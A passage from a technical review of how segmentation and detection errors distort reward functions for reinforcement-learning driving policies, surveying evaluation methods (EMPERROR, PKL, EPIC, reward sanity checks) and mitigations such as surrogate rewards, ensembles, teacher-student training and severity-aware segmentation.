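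Two features of the set-up probably softened the damage. The policy still had an intact colour image to fall back on. The category swaps also changed from one batch of images to the next, whereas a real segmentation model tends to repeat its mistakes. When the team tried a real robot in three homes, it blamed two failed searches for a bed on collisions with a sofa, which the segmentation model often confused with a bed. (The paper also reports that one of those homes had no bed within the robot's reach, so that search would have failed anyway.)

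The same noise may affect a reward formula quite differently, because the formula has no colour image to use when the mask is wrong. An easy first test would be to apply the three kinds of noise to the formula's mask and count how many dangerous frames lose their penalty.

*AEGIS* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a driving policy with a real network's mistakes instead of artificial noise. The policy controls the throttle and brake in the CARLA simulator and receives three consecutive segmentation masks. The team trained it on the simulator's exact masks, then for one test replaced them with the output of SegFormer, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. The car had to turn left through oncoming traffic or follow a vehicle that braked abruptly.

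AEGIS trains the policy to focus on the parts of the image where human drivers look. The team compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a policy that first imitated human driving. The table gives success rates with exact segmentation masks, then with masks predicted by SegFormer.

| Policy | Left turn (%) | Car following (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 65 / 55 | 62 / 57 |
| Imitation first | 23 / 26 | 46 / 17 |
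| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 33 / 14 | 18 / 17 |

AEGIS did best in every column, but the size of the drops is uncertain because each figure is an average over five training runs, with standard deviations from 14 to 48 points. The swap also removed classes that CARLA's masks include and Cityscapes lacks, such as bridges and road lines, so the policy lost some familiar labels even where SegFormer made no mistake.

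Segmentation errors could not affect the reward in this test because its formula uses no predicted masks. The reward gives 100 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 100 for a collision, with smaller terms for standing still and for the gap to the car ahead. The test also introduced SegFormer's errors only after training. Grabowsky and colleagues put faulty maps into training, but they also kept the reward exact.

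### Sampling realistic mistakes

A perception error model imitates the mistakes of a particular vision system. It takes the exact scene as input and returns an output the vision system might have produced. Testers can sample many different outputs for the same scene without rendering an image.

Simple models of this kind alter each object separately, for example by shifting one car or deleting one pedestrian. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) argue in *EMPERROR* that real detectors also make linked errors. A camera-based detector may report the same car twice at different distances, or misjudge a whole row of parked cars in a similar way. Their model therefore processes all objects together, along with a map of the road.

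Let $S$ be the exact list of objects, with their positions, sizes, headings and speeds, and let $M$ be the map. A network calculates a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for a set of random numbers $Z$, 32 for each object. A second network turns those numbers into a list of detected boxes $\tilde{B}$:

$$Z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(S, M),\, \sigma(S, M)\big), \qquad \tilde{B} = f(Z, S, M).$$

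Each draw of $Z$ gives a different pattern of errors. The model learned these patterns from nuScenes recordings by comparing the annotated objects with a real detector's output. It also has 128 spare slots for objects that the detector might report where none exist.

Hanselmann and colleagues built an imitation of each of three detectors and compared it with the original. For DETR3D, the gap in precision was 26 per cent smaller than with the best simpler model. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) describes error models that appeared to fit their training data about equally well but led a planner to perform differently. The team therefore also gave the sampled boxes to a planner, a network that imitates human drivers and outputs a path for the next three seconds. The planner's collision rate was close to its rate with the real detector's boxes.

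They then searched for harmful errors. For each scene, the search starts from the most typical error pattern and adjusts $Z$ in up to 100 small steps, each meant to bring the planned path closer to another road user. Each value in $Z$ must stay within a set number of standard deviations of its mean. If the search fails, it can start again with a different road user, up to five times in all. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision.

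| Imitated detector | Real detector output | Typical sampled errors | Search within 1 standard deviation | Search within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40 | 3.56 | 4.27 | 5.88 |
| BEVFormer | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 | 6.20 |
| StreamPETR | 3.40 | 3.58 | 4.77 | 6.28 |

The paper's main result is that collisions rose by up to 85 per cent. The largest rise was with BEVFormer, from 3.36 to 6.20 per cent of scenes. In the comparison the team plotted, the errors that caused these collisions were no larger overall than DETR3D's ordinary errors. They did more damage because of where they occurred. Most of them changed the planned speed, for instance by making the car accelerate or brake suddenly in stationary traffic.

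The 6.20 per cent is the share of scenes in which the search found at least one harmful error within the limits, not an estimate of how often the planner would crash. Suppose that in one scene, 160 of 1,000 randomly drawn error patterns leave out a pedestrian, and in another scene only one does. Random sampling would estimate the risks at 16 per cent and 0.1 per cent, but both scenes would count as failures if the search found one such pattern in each.

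EMPERROR tests a planner, not a reward, and the planner proposes paths for recorded scenes without driving them. The same method could test a reward that uses detected boxes, such as the object score in Drive-WM. Testers would sample many error patterns for a dangerous scene, compute the reward for each, and count how often the penalty disappears. They could also sample harmful patterns more often and correct for this with importance weights, because the model gives the probability of each $Z$. A mask-based reward would need an error model that produces masks.

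Such a model can only reproduce the kinds of mistakes in its training data. If the detector never encountered a ladder on the road in those recordings, sampling is unlikely to show how the detector would respond to one. EMPERROR also models each moment separately, so on its own it does not keep a missed pedestrian missing for the next two seconds. This matters for a reward that accumulates over a drive.

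### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

The tests so far introduce errors and count failures. Another approach measures how much each of a detector's existing errors would change the car's plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) proposed planning KL-divergence (PKL) for this purpose in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*.

PKL requires a planner that outputs probabilities instead of a single path. Philion and colleagues trained a network to predict where a car would be at a series of moments over roughly the next four seconds, given a map and the objects of the previous two seconds. For each moment, it spreads the probability over a grid of squares 30 cm wide. The planner runs once with the annotated objects $o^*$ and once with the detected objects $A(s)$, where $A$ is the detector and $s$ the sensor data. PKL adds up the differences between the two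 predictions:

$$\text{PKL}(A) = \sum_{0 < \Delta \le T} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*)\ \Big\|\ p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid A(s))\Big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(P \| Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln(P_i/Q_i)$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under $P$. A perfect detector therefore has a PKL of zero.

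An invented example with only two outcomes, stopping and driving on, shows how it works. With a pedestrian ahead, the planner gives stopping a probability of 95 per cent. If the detector misses the pedestrian, this falls to 10 per cent, and the divergence is

$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.10} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.90} \approx 2.0.$$

If the detector instead misses a car in a distant car park, and the probability of stopping falls only from 95 to 94 per cent, the divergence is about 0.001. The two misses could lower average precision by the same amount.

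To see whether people agreed with the metric, Philion and colleagues showed online workers pairs of faulty detections for the same scene and asked which was more dangerous. The researchers chose 75 scenes in which PKL disagreed with the nuScenes detection score, a standard measure that combines average precision with errors in position, size and heading. The workers agreed with PKL in 79 per cent of 730 responses. Some comments suggested that not everyone had understood the task.

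PKL captures context that detection scores leave out. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) reports that the detector MEGVII had nearly the same average precision when the car was stationary (0.49) as when it moved very slowly (0.51), but its PKL was about ten times higher when the car moved (1.35 against 0.13). The paper also notes that the planner is not given the intended route, so it may be unable to determine whether to turn left or right at a junction. This makes its predictions a less reliable basis for judging a detector.

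A more fundamental objection is that a large change of plan need not be dangerous. If the error in the example above is reversed, so that the detector reports a pedestrian on a clear road, the probability of stopping rises from 10 to 95 per cent and the divergence is about 2.4. This measure therefore rates an unnecessary stop as worse than failing to stop for a pedestrian.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, make this objection with traffic cones. A cone that does not exist can cause a long but harmless detour, while a small error in the position of a real cone can make the car hit it with hardly any change of course. They propose measuring the change in the planner's preferences instead. Let $U(s, a)$ be the utility of action $a$ in scene $s$, and let $q$ be the distribution of scenes that the perception system considers possible. The preference for action $a$ over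 action $b$ is

$$\xi(q; a, b) = \mathbb{E}_q[U(s, a)] - \mathbb{E}_q[U(s, b)].$$

Li and Yang split every perception error into a part that affects the choice between two actions and a part that does not. In one of their examples, a car approaching a cone can drive on or brake hard. Braking always carries a penalty of 5, and hitting the cone carries a penalty of 10. The cone stands at the edge of the road, so driving on is better by 5. The perception system places it in the car's path, which makes braking better by 5. If the system instead placed the cone at the opposite edge of the road, the error would be larger in metres, but driving on would still be better by 5.

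This is close to a test of a reward, because a utility function does the same job as a reward. At the invented crossing from earlier, 4 m/s scores 0.24 higher than 8 m/s with a correct mask and 0.40 lower when the mask misses the pedestrian, so the preference shifts by 0.64 and changes sign. But the method assumes the utility function is correct. If a rule fails to treat painted road as road, the preferences it produces are wrong even with a perfect mask, and the comparison would use them as the standard.

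In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested whether such metrics predict driving performance. They put 16 detectors into a complete driving system in CARLA and compared the detectors' scores with how well the system drove. The nuScenes detection score, which the online workers had mostly rejected, correlated with driving performance better than average precision did. Schreier and colleagues also warn against relying only on planner-based metrics. Their experiment is a useful model for testing rewards because it checks a convenient score against driving performance, though their driving system used the detections directly rather than learning from them.

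### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Testers can also compare two reward functions directly, without a planner. The average difference between their values is a misleading measure, because multiplying every reward by ten changes the values but leaves the best policy unchanged. The same is true of adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward, where $\Phi$ is any score for a state, such as progress along the route, and $s'$ is the state that follows $s$.

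A method called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) removes both effects. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s', A, S') - R(s, A, S') - \gamma R(S, A, S')\big].$$

Capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Any term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ cancels out. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of situations, and converts it to a distance:

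$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in ways that leave the best policy unchanged, and 1 for exact opposites.

In a small version of the invented crossing, the road is either clear or has a pedestrian 20 m ahead, and in each scene the car travels at 8 or 4 m/s. The faulty mask always misses the pedestrian. Setting $\gamma$ to zero simplifies the arithmetic because only the immediate reward counts. The standard form is then the reward minus its average over the two speeds in the same scene.

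| Scene and speed | Reward from the correct mask | Reward from the faulty mask |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road, 8 m/s | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Clear road, 4 m/s | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Pedestrian, 8 m/s | −0.12 | +0.20 |
| Pedestrian, 4 m/s | +0.12 | −0.20 |

The distance is 0.62 if half the situations include the pedestrian, 0.08 if one in 100 does, and 0.0025 if one in 100,000 does. In all three cases, the faulty reward favours speeding in every scene with a pedestrian, so a small distance over ordinary traffic is weak evidence of safety. Over the pedestrian scenes alone, the distance is 1, the largest possible value, so testers should report the distance for dangerous scenes separately.

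EPIC's random draws cause another problem for driving, because they combine states that cannot follow each other. The smoothness term in the reward by Asodia and colleagues penalises the square of the change in speed. With an invented weight of 0.1, braking hard from 8 to 7.2 m/s within a tenth of a second gives a penalty of 0.064. In a random pair of states, the car might jump from 0 to 8 m/s in the same time, which gives a penalty of 6.4, or 20 times the penalty for speeding towards the pedestrian. If both rewards contain the same smoothness term, these impossible jumps can make them look more alike than they are. A vision-based reward may also return arbitrary values for a sequence of images that no camera could record.

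A later method, DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), samples the next states from a model of how the environment changes. This keeps the comparison close to transitions that can happen, but it requires such a model.

Both methods need a reference reward, so they are easiest to use in a simulator when testing for perception errors. They also don't account for the policy learned from the reward, which may spend most of its time in situations that were rare in the comparison. Neither distance measures how many collisions that policy would have.

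### Sanity checks for driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) offers eight simpler checks, most of which need no trained policy. The paper reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studies ten of their rewards closely.

One check compares a drive in which the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. People would rank these without hesitation, but seven of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation gave the crash the higher total.

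A related check asks how much risk a reward tolerates. Let $G$ be the total reward of a drive, and let $p$ be the chance of arriving safely at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrived}) + (1 - p)\,G(\text{crashed}).$$

Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have favoured driving with about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States.

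With the invented weights from earlier, the mask-based reward is 0.80 per frame at 8 m/s on a clear road. A trip of 1,000 frames scores 800 points, a crash halfway scores 400 minus the collision penalty, and a parked car scores zero. The penalty must exceed 400 for the crash to rank below parking. It must be about 800,000 for a driver who crashes more than once in 1,000 trips to score worse on average than a parked car.

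Testers can use the check to test vision by computing the totals from predicted masks. With the formula by Asodia and colleagues, a mask that omits the pedestrian also cancels the collision penalty, so the crash earns at least 400 points no matter how large the penalty is. A crash that passes the check with an exact mask can therefore fail it with a predicted one. Knox and colleagues calculated their totals from the formulas alone, which would not reveal this fault.

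One check for reward loopholes could also expose vision errors. It starts with an odd behaviour in a trained policy, such as staying close behind vans, and compares the total reward for that drive with the total for a nearly identical drive without the behaviour. If the odd drive gets a higher total reward with predicted segmentation masks but a lower one with exact masks, the vision model is causing the loophole. If it gets a higher reward with both, the reward formula is the cause. The comparison needs a simulator because a recording has no images of the alternative drive.

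The check for missing attributes can catch one vision fault, a class list that omits something the reward should consider, such as wheelchairs. The other four checks cover flaws in how researchers design and describe the reward: encouraging a driving style instead of an outcome, including two terms that measure the same thing, tuning weights by trial and error, and describing the training problem incompletely. A reward could pass all four even if its vision model missed every pedestrian at dusk.

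AEGIS shows the kind of flaw these checks find without any vision error. Its reward subtracts 1 point for each step at a standstill and 100 for a collision. Without discounting, which is how Knox and colleagues calculate, waiting at a junction for more than 100 steps is worse than crashing at once. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Zhuang and colleagues used for the left turn, even endless waiting costs at most 20 points, so the order is correct. (As printed, the settings multiply the standstill penalty by −1, which would turn it into a bonus. This is presumably a slip.)

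### A test of the whole chain

None of the studies described so far compares policies that differ only in whether their reward came from exact or predicted masks. The parts needed for this comparison exist, and CARLA could supply all the data.

The test would use recorded drives for which the simulator stores the images, exact masks and true positions. A segmentation model would predict masks for the same frames. Researchers would then compute the reward from the true positions, from the exact masks and from the predicted masks. Comparing the three rewards would separate the segmentation model's errors from the reward formula's.

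The definition of danger must not depend on a mask. A frame could count as dangerous if the simulator's record shows that the car would reach a pedestrian within, say, two seconds at its current speed. A false-safe error occurs when slowing down is the better action according to the record, but the computed reward is higher for keeping the speed. The figure to report is

$$\text{false-safe rate} = \frac{\text{dangerous frames with a false-safe error}}{\text{all dangerous frames}}.$$

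Dividing the number of errors by all frames would hide the problem, since most frames are safe. Researchers should also report how many separate encounters the errors came from, because frames from the same encounter are not independent trials.

Next, they would train one policy on each reward, with the same learning algorithm and the same exact masks as the policy's input. The input needs as much care as the reward, because a policy that drives with faulty masks may crash for that reason alone. The four possible combinations are:

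| | Reward from exact masks | Reward from predicted masks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy receives exact masks | Baseline | Effect of the faulty reward alone |
| Policy receives predicted masks | Effect of the faulty input alone | Both effects together |

AEGIS and the study by Grabowsky and colleagues belong roughly in the lower left, where the input is faulty and the reward is exact. The upper right, where only the reward is faulty, is the missing experiment. The lower right, where both are faulty, is closest to a car whose developers use one vision model both for training rewards and for driving.

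Training one more policy would help explain the result. Its reward would be computed from exact masks, then given as many errors as the predicted masks cause, but in random frames. If this policy drives as badly as the one trained on the predicted-mask reward, the damage comes from the number of errors. If it drives better, the damage comes from errors that recur in the same kinds of scene, and an average error rate would be a poor guide to safety.

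Researchers would compare the trained policies on the collisions recorded by the simulator, distance covered and timeouts. They should then measure the false-safe rate again on the frames that each policy produces. A higher rate than on the original recordings would show that training had led the car towards scenes the vision model gets wrong.

Asodia and colleagues ran a similar comparison in CARLA, but they did not include a policy trained on rewards from exact masks. Adding one would be a small change, although an online learner would be a harder test of the reward than their offline algorithms, which stay near the recorded driving.

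Most of the effort would go into repeating test drives and training runs. Distinguishing a collision rate of 2 per cent from one of 4 per cent takes about 1,140 test drives per policy, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and with the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Variation between training runs is a bigger obstacle. If success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, as they did for AEGIS in the left turn, detecting a ten-point difference takes about 114 training runs for each reward, whereas Zhuang and colleagues used five. Starting both policies of a pair from the same random seed and testing them in identical traffic could reduce the number of runs needed, to the extent that their results are then positively correlated.

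## Ways to make the reward less sensitive to perception errors

### Rewards from a simulator's exact record

Vision errors cannot affect a reward computed from a simulator's exact positions, but a car on a real road doesn't have those positions. Two systems from 2026 address this by first using reinforcement learning to train a teacher policy that receives exact positions, then training a student that receives only camera images to copy the teacher.

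In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive alongside each other. The reward was a weighted sum of terms such as collisions, leaving the road and comfort. The weights changed at random between drives, so some copies drove cautiously and others aggressively. A student model drove in Gigapixel, a simulator that draws cars and people as plain boxes. In each situation the student reached, the teacher supplied the path it would have taken, and the student was trained to match it. Finally, the team retrained the student's vision network on pairs of simulated and real images and left the planning part unchanged.

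In HUGSIM, a photorealistic driving simulator, the student scored 38.5. The same network trained on human driving scored 35.7, or 38.1 with extra simulated data. At the hardest of the four difficulty levels, however, the student scored only 21.6, while the network trained on human driving scored 32.5.

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, trains its teacher in simulated worlds built from nuPlan recordings, up to 196,608 of them at once. The teacher's reward at each step is

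$$r_t = h_t + (1 - d_t)\left(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\right).$$

Here $h_t$ is a penalty for a serious safety event, $d_t$ is 1 if such an event ends the drive and 0 otherwise, and $g_t$ is a one-off bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores $q_{t,k}$ lie between 0 and 1 and cover safety, traffic rules and comfort. Because the formula multiplies them, a high comfort score cannot make up for a low safety score. A simulated drive lasts 110 steps, so these scores add at most one point in total.

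The camera-only student scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, slightly above the human driver's 94.8. That comparison makes the system look a little better than it is, because the network that ranks its candidate paths trained on NAVSIM's scores. The student's 46.6 in HUGSIM is stronger evidence, since it had no training there.

In both systems, vision errors affect the deployed car instead of the reward. If the student's vision network misses a pedestrian, the student plans as if the road were empty, however accurate the teacher's reward was. This is still better than a vision-based reward, because training never rewarded the policy for approaching people the camera misses.

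Copying can also lose some of the teacher's caution. Suppose a van hides a pedestrian in one of every 100 scenes that look identical to the student. A teacher that knows every position stops in that one scene and drives at 8 m/s in the other 99. A student that minimises its squared error in speed learns to drive at 7.92 m/s in all of them. A learner with a collision penalty of its own could find it worthwhile to slow down whenever a van hides the crossing. (DriveZero's student proposes several paths, so one of them could be a stop, but it still has to choose between them from the image.)

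DriveZero's record is also exact only within its simulated worlds. If nuPlan's boxes omit a person, the teacher's path may run through someone who is visible in the student's camera image. Pedestrians follow their recorded movements and cannot react to the car. Those who enter the recording late appear only if the car is within 5 m of where the human driver was at that moment, so a car that is further behind or ahead meets fewer of them.

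### Correcting for a known error rate

If engineers know how often a reward is wrong, they can change its values so that the errors cancel on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, worked this out for rewards with a limited number of values. (They are not the team behind Drive-WM.)

Take a reward with two possible values, $r_+$ for safe and $r_-$ for dangerous. Let $e_-$ be the chance that a dangerous frame receives $r_+$, and $e_+$ the chance that a safe frame receives $r_-$. The learner replaces each observed reward with a surrogate:

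$$\hat r = \frac{(1-e_-)\,r_+ - e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-} \quad \text{if it observes } r_+,$$

$$\hat r = \frac{(1-e_+)\,r_- - e_-\,r_+}{1-e_+-e_-} \quad \text{if it observes } r_-.$$

At the invented crossing, driving at 8 m/s earns −0.32 if the mask shows the pedestrian and +0.80 if it does not. Let the model miss 20 per cent of pedestrians and report a phantom in 5 per cent of clear frames. The surrogates are then −0.62 and +0.87. In a dangerous frame, the learner receives on average

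$$0.8 \times (-0.62) + 0.2 \times 0.87 \approx -0.32,$$

which is the correct reward.

The surrogate rewards add noise because they lie further apart than the original values. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that implies the learner may need up to $1/(1-e_+-e_-)^2$ times as much data. That factor is 1.8 in this example and 100 if the two error rates add up to 90 per cent. If they add up to 100 per cent, the observed reward carries no information and the formula divides by zero.

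The method did well in simple control tasks and games. In CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a cart and can score at most 200, one algorithm under heavy noise scored 17 without surrogate rewards and 189 with them. Across five Atari games, the method raised the average score by 81 per cent at a noise level of 30 per cent. The gains were uneven, and the score in *Seaquest* fell from 409 to 262.

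The correction assumes that error rates are the same in every scene. Suppose that one dangerous frame in five is at dusk, and that the model misses 90 per cent of pedestrians at dusk but only 2.5 per cent in daylight. The overall rate is still 20 per cent, so the surrogates don't change. But at dusk, driving at 8 m/s towards a pedestrian earns 0.73 on average, up from 0.69 without the correction, so the incentive to speed grows slightly. In daylight the same action earns −0.58, which is too harsh.

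Engineers could estimate a separate error rate for dusk, but they would need correct labels for dusk scenes. Wang and colleagues estimate unknown error rates by collecting repeated rewards for the same situation and treating the most common value as true. When the vision system misses 90 per cent of pedestrians, the most common value is wrong, and the method counts the few correct detections as errors. For Atari games, they treated neighbouring frames as the same situation, but in driving, neighbouring frames would often share the same vision mistake.

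*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals. Its error model also covers noise that changes which policy is best. But it assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true reward, not on the scene, so it too cannot represent a segmentation model that fails mainly at dusk.

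### Subtracting a penalty for disagreement

Another option needs no error rates. Engineers train several vision models, compute a reward from each, and subtract a multiple of the disagreement:

$$r = \bar r - \lambda\,\sigma,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the rewards, $\sigma$ their standard deviation and $\lambda$ a weight. None of the driving rewards described so far includes such a term, but the invented crossing shows what it would do with five models.

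| Models that miss the pedestrian | Speed | Average reward | Reward with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8 m/s | +0.13 | −0.42 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 m/s | +0.11 | −0.12 |
| 5 of 5 | 8 m/s | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 m/s | +0.40 | +0.40 |

When two of the five models miss the pedestrian, averaging alone still makes the higher speed slightly better. Adding the penalty for disagreement makes stopping, which earns zero, the best choice. When all five miss the pedestrian, they agree, so the penalty is zero. Similar networks often fail in the same frames, so adding a sixth of the same kind may help little.

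The penalty also makes the car overly cautious. If one of the five models detects an object that isn't there on a clear road, the reward at 8 m/s falls from 0.58 to 0.13. With $\lambda = 2$ it falls to −0.32, and standing still gives the highest reward. Applying the weight only in certain places, such as near crossings, reduces this problem, but engineers then have to know in advance where the danger is.

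### Paying less often

Huang and colleagues, whose game experiments suggested that undeserved rewards do more harm than missing ones, also propose a remedy. Their vision-language model scores how well an agent's recent behaviour $\tau$ matches an instruction $l$. The original reward could pay again and again for a fairly good match. The replacement, BiMI (short for binary mutual information), pays at most once per instruction, and only for a very good match:

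$$r = \max\big(\mathbb{1}[\,p(l \mid \tau) \ge \hat q\,] - p(l),\ 0\big).$$

Here $p(l \mid \tau)$ is the match score, $\hat q$ is a threshold, and $p(l)$ is the share of time steps in which the previous version of the policy passed the threshold. The team reasons that a signal that fires often is probably unreliable, so an instruction that seems fulfilled 30 per cent of the time earns a reward of 0.7 instead of 1. The team sets $\hat q$ from examples of correct behaviour so that a chosen share of them passes. This limits how many deserved rewards the agent loses, but does not guarantee a limit on undeserved ones.

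The table shows the scores for one of the two vision-language reward models. The agent receives the exploration reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and this reward uses no vision-language model.

| Reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vision-language reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| One-off reward above the threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
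| Exploration reward alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| BiMI and exploration reward | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI tripled the score in Minigrid, improved it a little in *Montezuma's Revenge* and lowered it in Crafter. The average gain across the games was 67 per cent for this model and 22 per cent for the other. But adding BiMI to the exploration reward clearly helped only in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Crafter, the agent did much better with no vision-language reward.

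Subtracting the signal's frequency would work badly for driving because the road is clear in most frames. If a "clear road" signal fired 95 per cent of the time, ordinary driving would earn only 0.05. The demanding threshold suits driving better. In the earlier example of noise around a cut-off, dangerous frames lay one standard deviation on the penalised side of the cut-off, and noise left 16 per cent of them unpenalised. Moving the cut-off another standard deviation away, so that weaker evidence of danger triggers the penalty, reduces this to 2.3 per cent.

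If safe frames lay equally far on the other side of the old cut-off, half of them would now trigger a false alarm. That might be tolerable with the formula by Asodia and colleagues, where phantoms had to appear in more than half of clear frames to slow a car limited to 8 m/s. Other formulas tolerate fewer false alarms, and no cut-off helps when a pedestrian is entirely missing from the mask.

### Evidence from a second source

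A learner that discovers the reward of a scene only by visiting it cannot tell a good scene from a corrupt one that pays well. Everitt and colleagues, who proved how badly such a learner can do, also show when it can recover. It needs evidence about a scene from somewhere other than the scene itself. If at most $q$ sources are corrupt, the learner can find the true reward of every scene under either of two conditions:

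- At least one source for that scene is known to be sound.
- More than $2q$ sources assess it, so that the honest ones always form a majority.

The average loss per step then falls to zero over time. In their proof, the sources are other states from which the learner receives information. For example, a robot may be back in the laboratory, where a person evaluates what it did earlier.

Majority voting also works across sensors if their faults are separate. Suppose a camera model misses a pedestrian at dusk, but a lidar detects the person because it supplies its own light, and a human rater sees the near-miss in the recording the next day. The majority vote is right as long as no more than one of the three is wrong.

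A vote among the lidar, camera and rater may fail in fog, because the lidar and camera can both miss a pedestrian and outvote the rater. A designer who trusts the rater should therefore let the rater's judgement override the sensors. This corresponds to the condition in which one source is known to be reliable.

Human raters, however, can assess only a fraction of the frames, because an hour of driving at ten frames per second contains 36,000. Sending them the frames in which camera and lidar disagree uses their time well but can miss a pedestrian that neither sensor detected, so they also need some randomly chosen frames. Raters make mistakes too, as the A2D2 annotator did with the pedestrian behind the road sign. But unlike a second sensor, they can also catch errors in the reward formula, such as a rule that ignores which way a person is walking.

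### Optimising less hard

When no better evidence is available, Everitt and colleagues also propose stopping the learner from pursuing the highest reward. A quantilising agent explores, lists every state whose observed reward is above a threshold, and picks one at random.

Take the earlier example of 100 uncertified states, two of them corrupt, where an ordinary learner could lose 0.99 points per step out of a possible 1. With the best threshold, about 0.86, and the assumption that high rewards are common, at least 14 states qualify. At most two of those are corrupt, so the agent most likely picks a sound one. In general, with $q$ corrupt states out of $n$, the average loss is at most

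$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/n}\right)^2,$$

which is 0.26 here. If only one state in 1,000 is corrupt, it is 0.06.

This version requires an agent that can stay in the state it picks, which a car cannot do. Choosing at random among high-scoring driving policies would not give the same protection, because they could all collect their extra reward by speeding past the same dark crossing. The general method therefore looks for policies that earn their rewards in different places. However, it has to evaluate every possible policy first, and Everitt and colleagues call it unsuitable for practical use.

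Milder limits are already in use. Offline algorithms that stay close to recorded driving have less opportunity to exploit a faulty reward. DriveZero's teacher switches from its usual action to an alternative only if the alternative scores better by a fixed margin, because a small difference may be an error in the estimate. These limits don't correct the reward. They also hold back real improvements, so a car trained on recordings of mediocre driving will not learn to drive much better.

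### Training vision on the consequences of its mistakes

Standard segmentation training treats all wrong labels alike. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. If a model gives a pedestrian's pixel a 60 per cent chance of being "person", the loss is 0.51 whether the other 40 per cent goes to "rider" or to "road". For a driving reward, mistaking a person for a rider may be harmless, but mistaking a person for road may remove the penalty.

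Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Wasserstein Training for Severity-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, give every pair of classes its own severity. When each pixel has one correct class $j$, their loss simplifies to

$$L = \sum_i s_i\, f(d_{i,j}),$$

where $s_i$ is the probability the model gives to class $i$, $d_{i,j}$ is the severity of confusing class $i$ with the correct class $j$, and $f$ is an increasing function. If mistaking a person for a rider has a severity of 1 and for road a severity of 10 (invented values, with $f$ leaving them unchanged), the two mistakes above cost 0.4 and 4. The severities need not be symmetric, so labelling road as a person can cost less than the reverse.

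Engineers can set these values by hand, or learn them in the CARLA simulator by alternating between training the segmentation model and training a driving policy that uses its internal features. Liu and colleagues report that results improved significantly on the classes they marked as important, and that a simulated car kept driving much longer. They used older segmentation networks, so newer models may gain less.

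The drawback is more false alarms. Suppose a pixel has a 20 per cent chance of belonging to a person and an 80 per cent chance of being road. If the severity is 10 for a missed person and 1 for a false detection, the label "road" has an expected severity of 2 and "person" has one of 0.8. A model trained with this loss alone would put all its probability on "person" whenever the chance of a person exceeded one in 11, so its probabilities would be poor measures of its confidence.

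In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) directly measure how perception errors affect driving. They used reinforcement learning to train an object detector rather than a segmentation model. The detector takes a camera image and, as its action, outputs a set of boxes, which a fixed controller uses to drive a simulated car. A rulebook then scores the exact record of the drive for collisions, distance to obstacles, unnecessary braking and failure to make progress. The collision penalty is proportional to the square of the speed.

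The team compared a detector trained only to match the correct boxes with one trained only on the rulebook. They trained both in clear weather, then tested them in driving on a different map. Lower violation scores are better. "Relevant objects" are those in the car's lane that the rules take into account.

| Test | Trained on boxes | Trained on the rulebook |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, clear weather | 105.6 | 76.5 |
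| Violations, fog | 479.3 | 129.4 |
| Accuracy on relevant objects, clear weather | 54% | 84% |
| Accuracy on relevant objects, same fog | 25% | 63% |
| Accuracy on other objects, clear weather | 66% | 58% |

The detector became better at finding objects that affect the drive and somewhat worse at finding others, which was the intended trade-off. In the densest fog tested, though, it was accurate on only 28 per cent of relevant objects. Fan and colleagues do not report how much the results vary across repeated training runs, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

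A parked car that doesn't matter in one drive may matter in the next, and a detector trained for one controller may miss it. Training on consequences also covers only the objects and conditions in the simulator, so a model cannot learn about a chain across an alley if no simulated alley has one.

### Rewards without a detector

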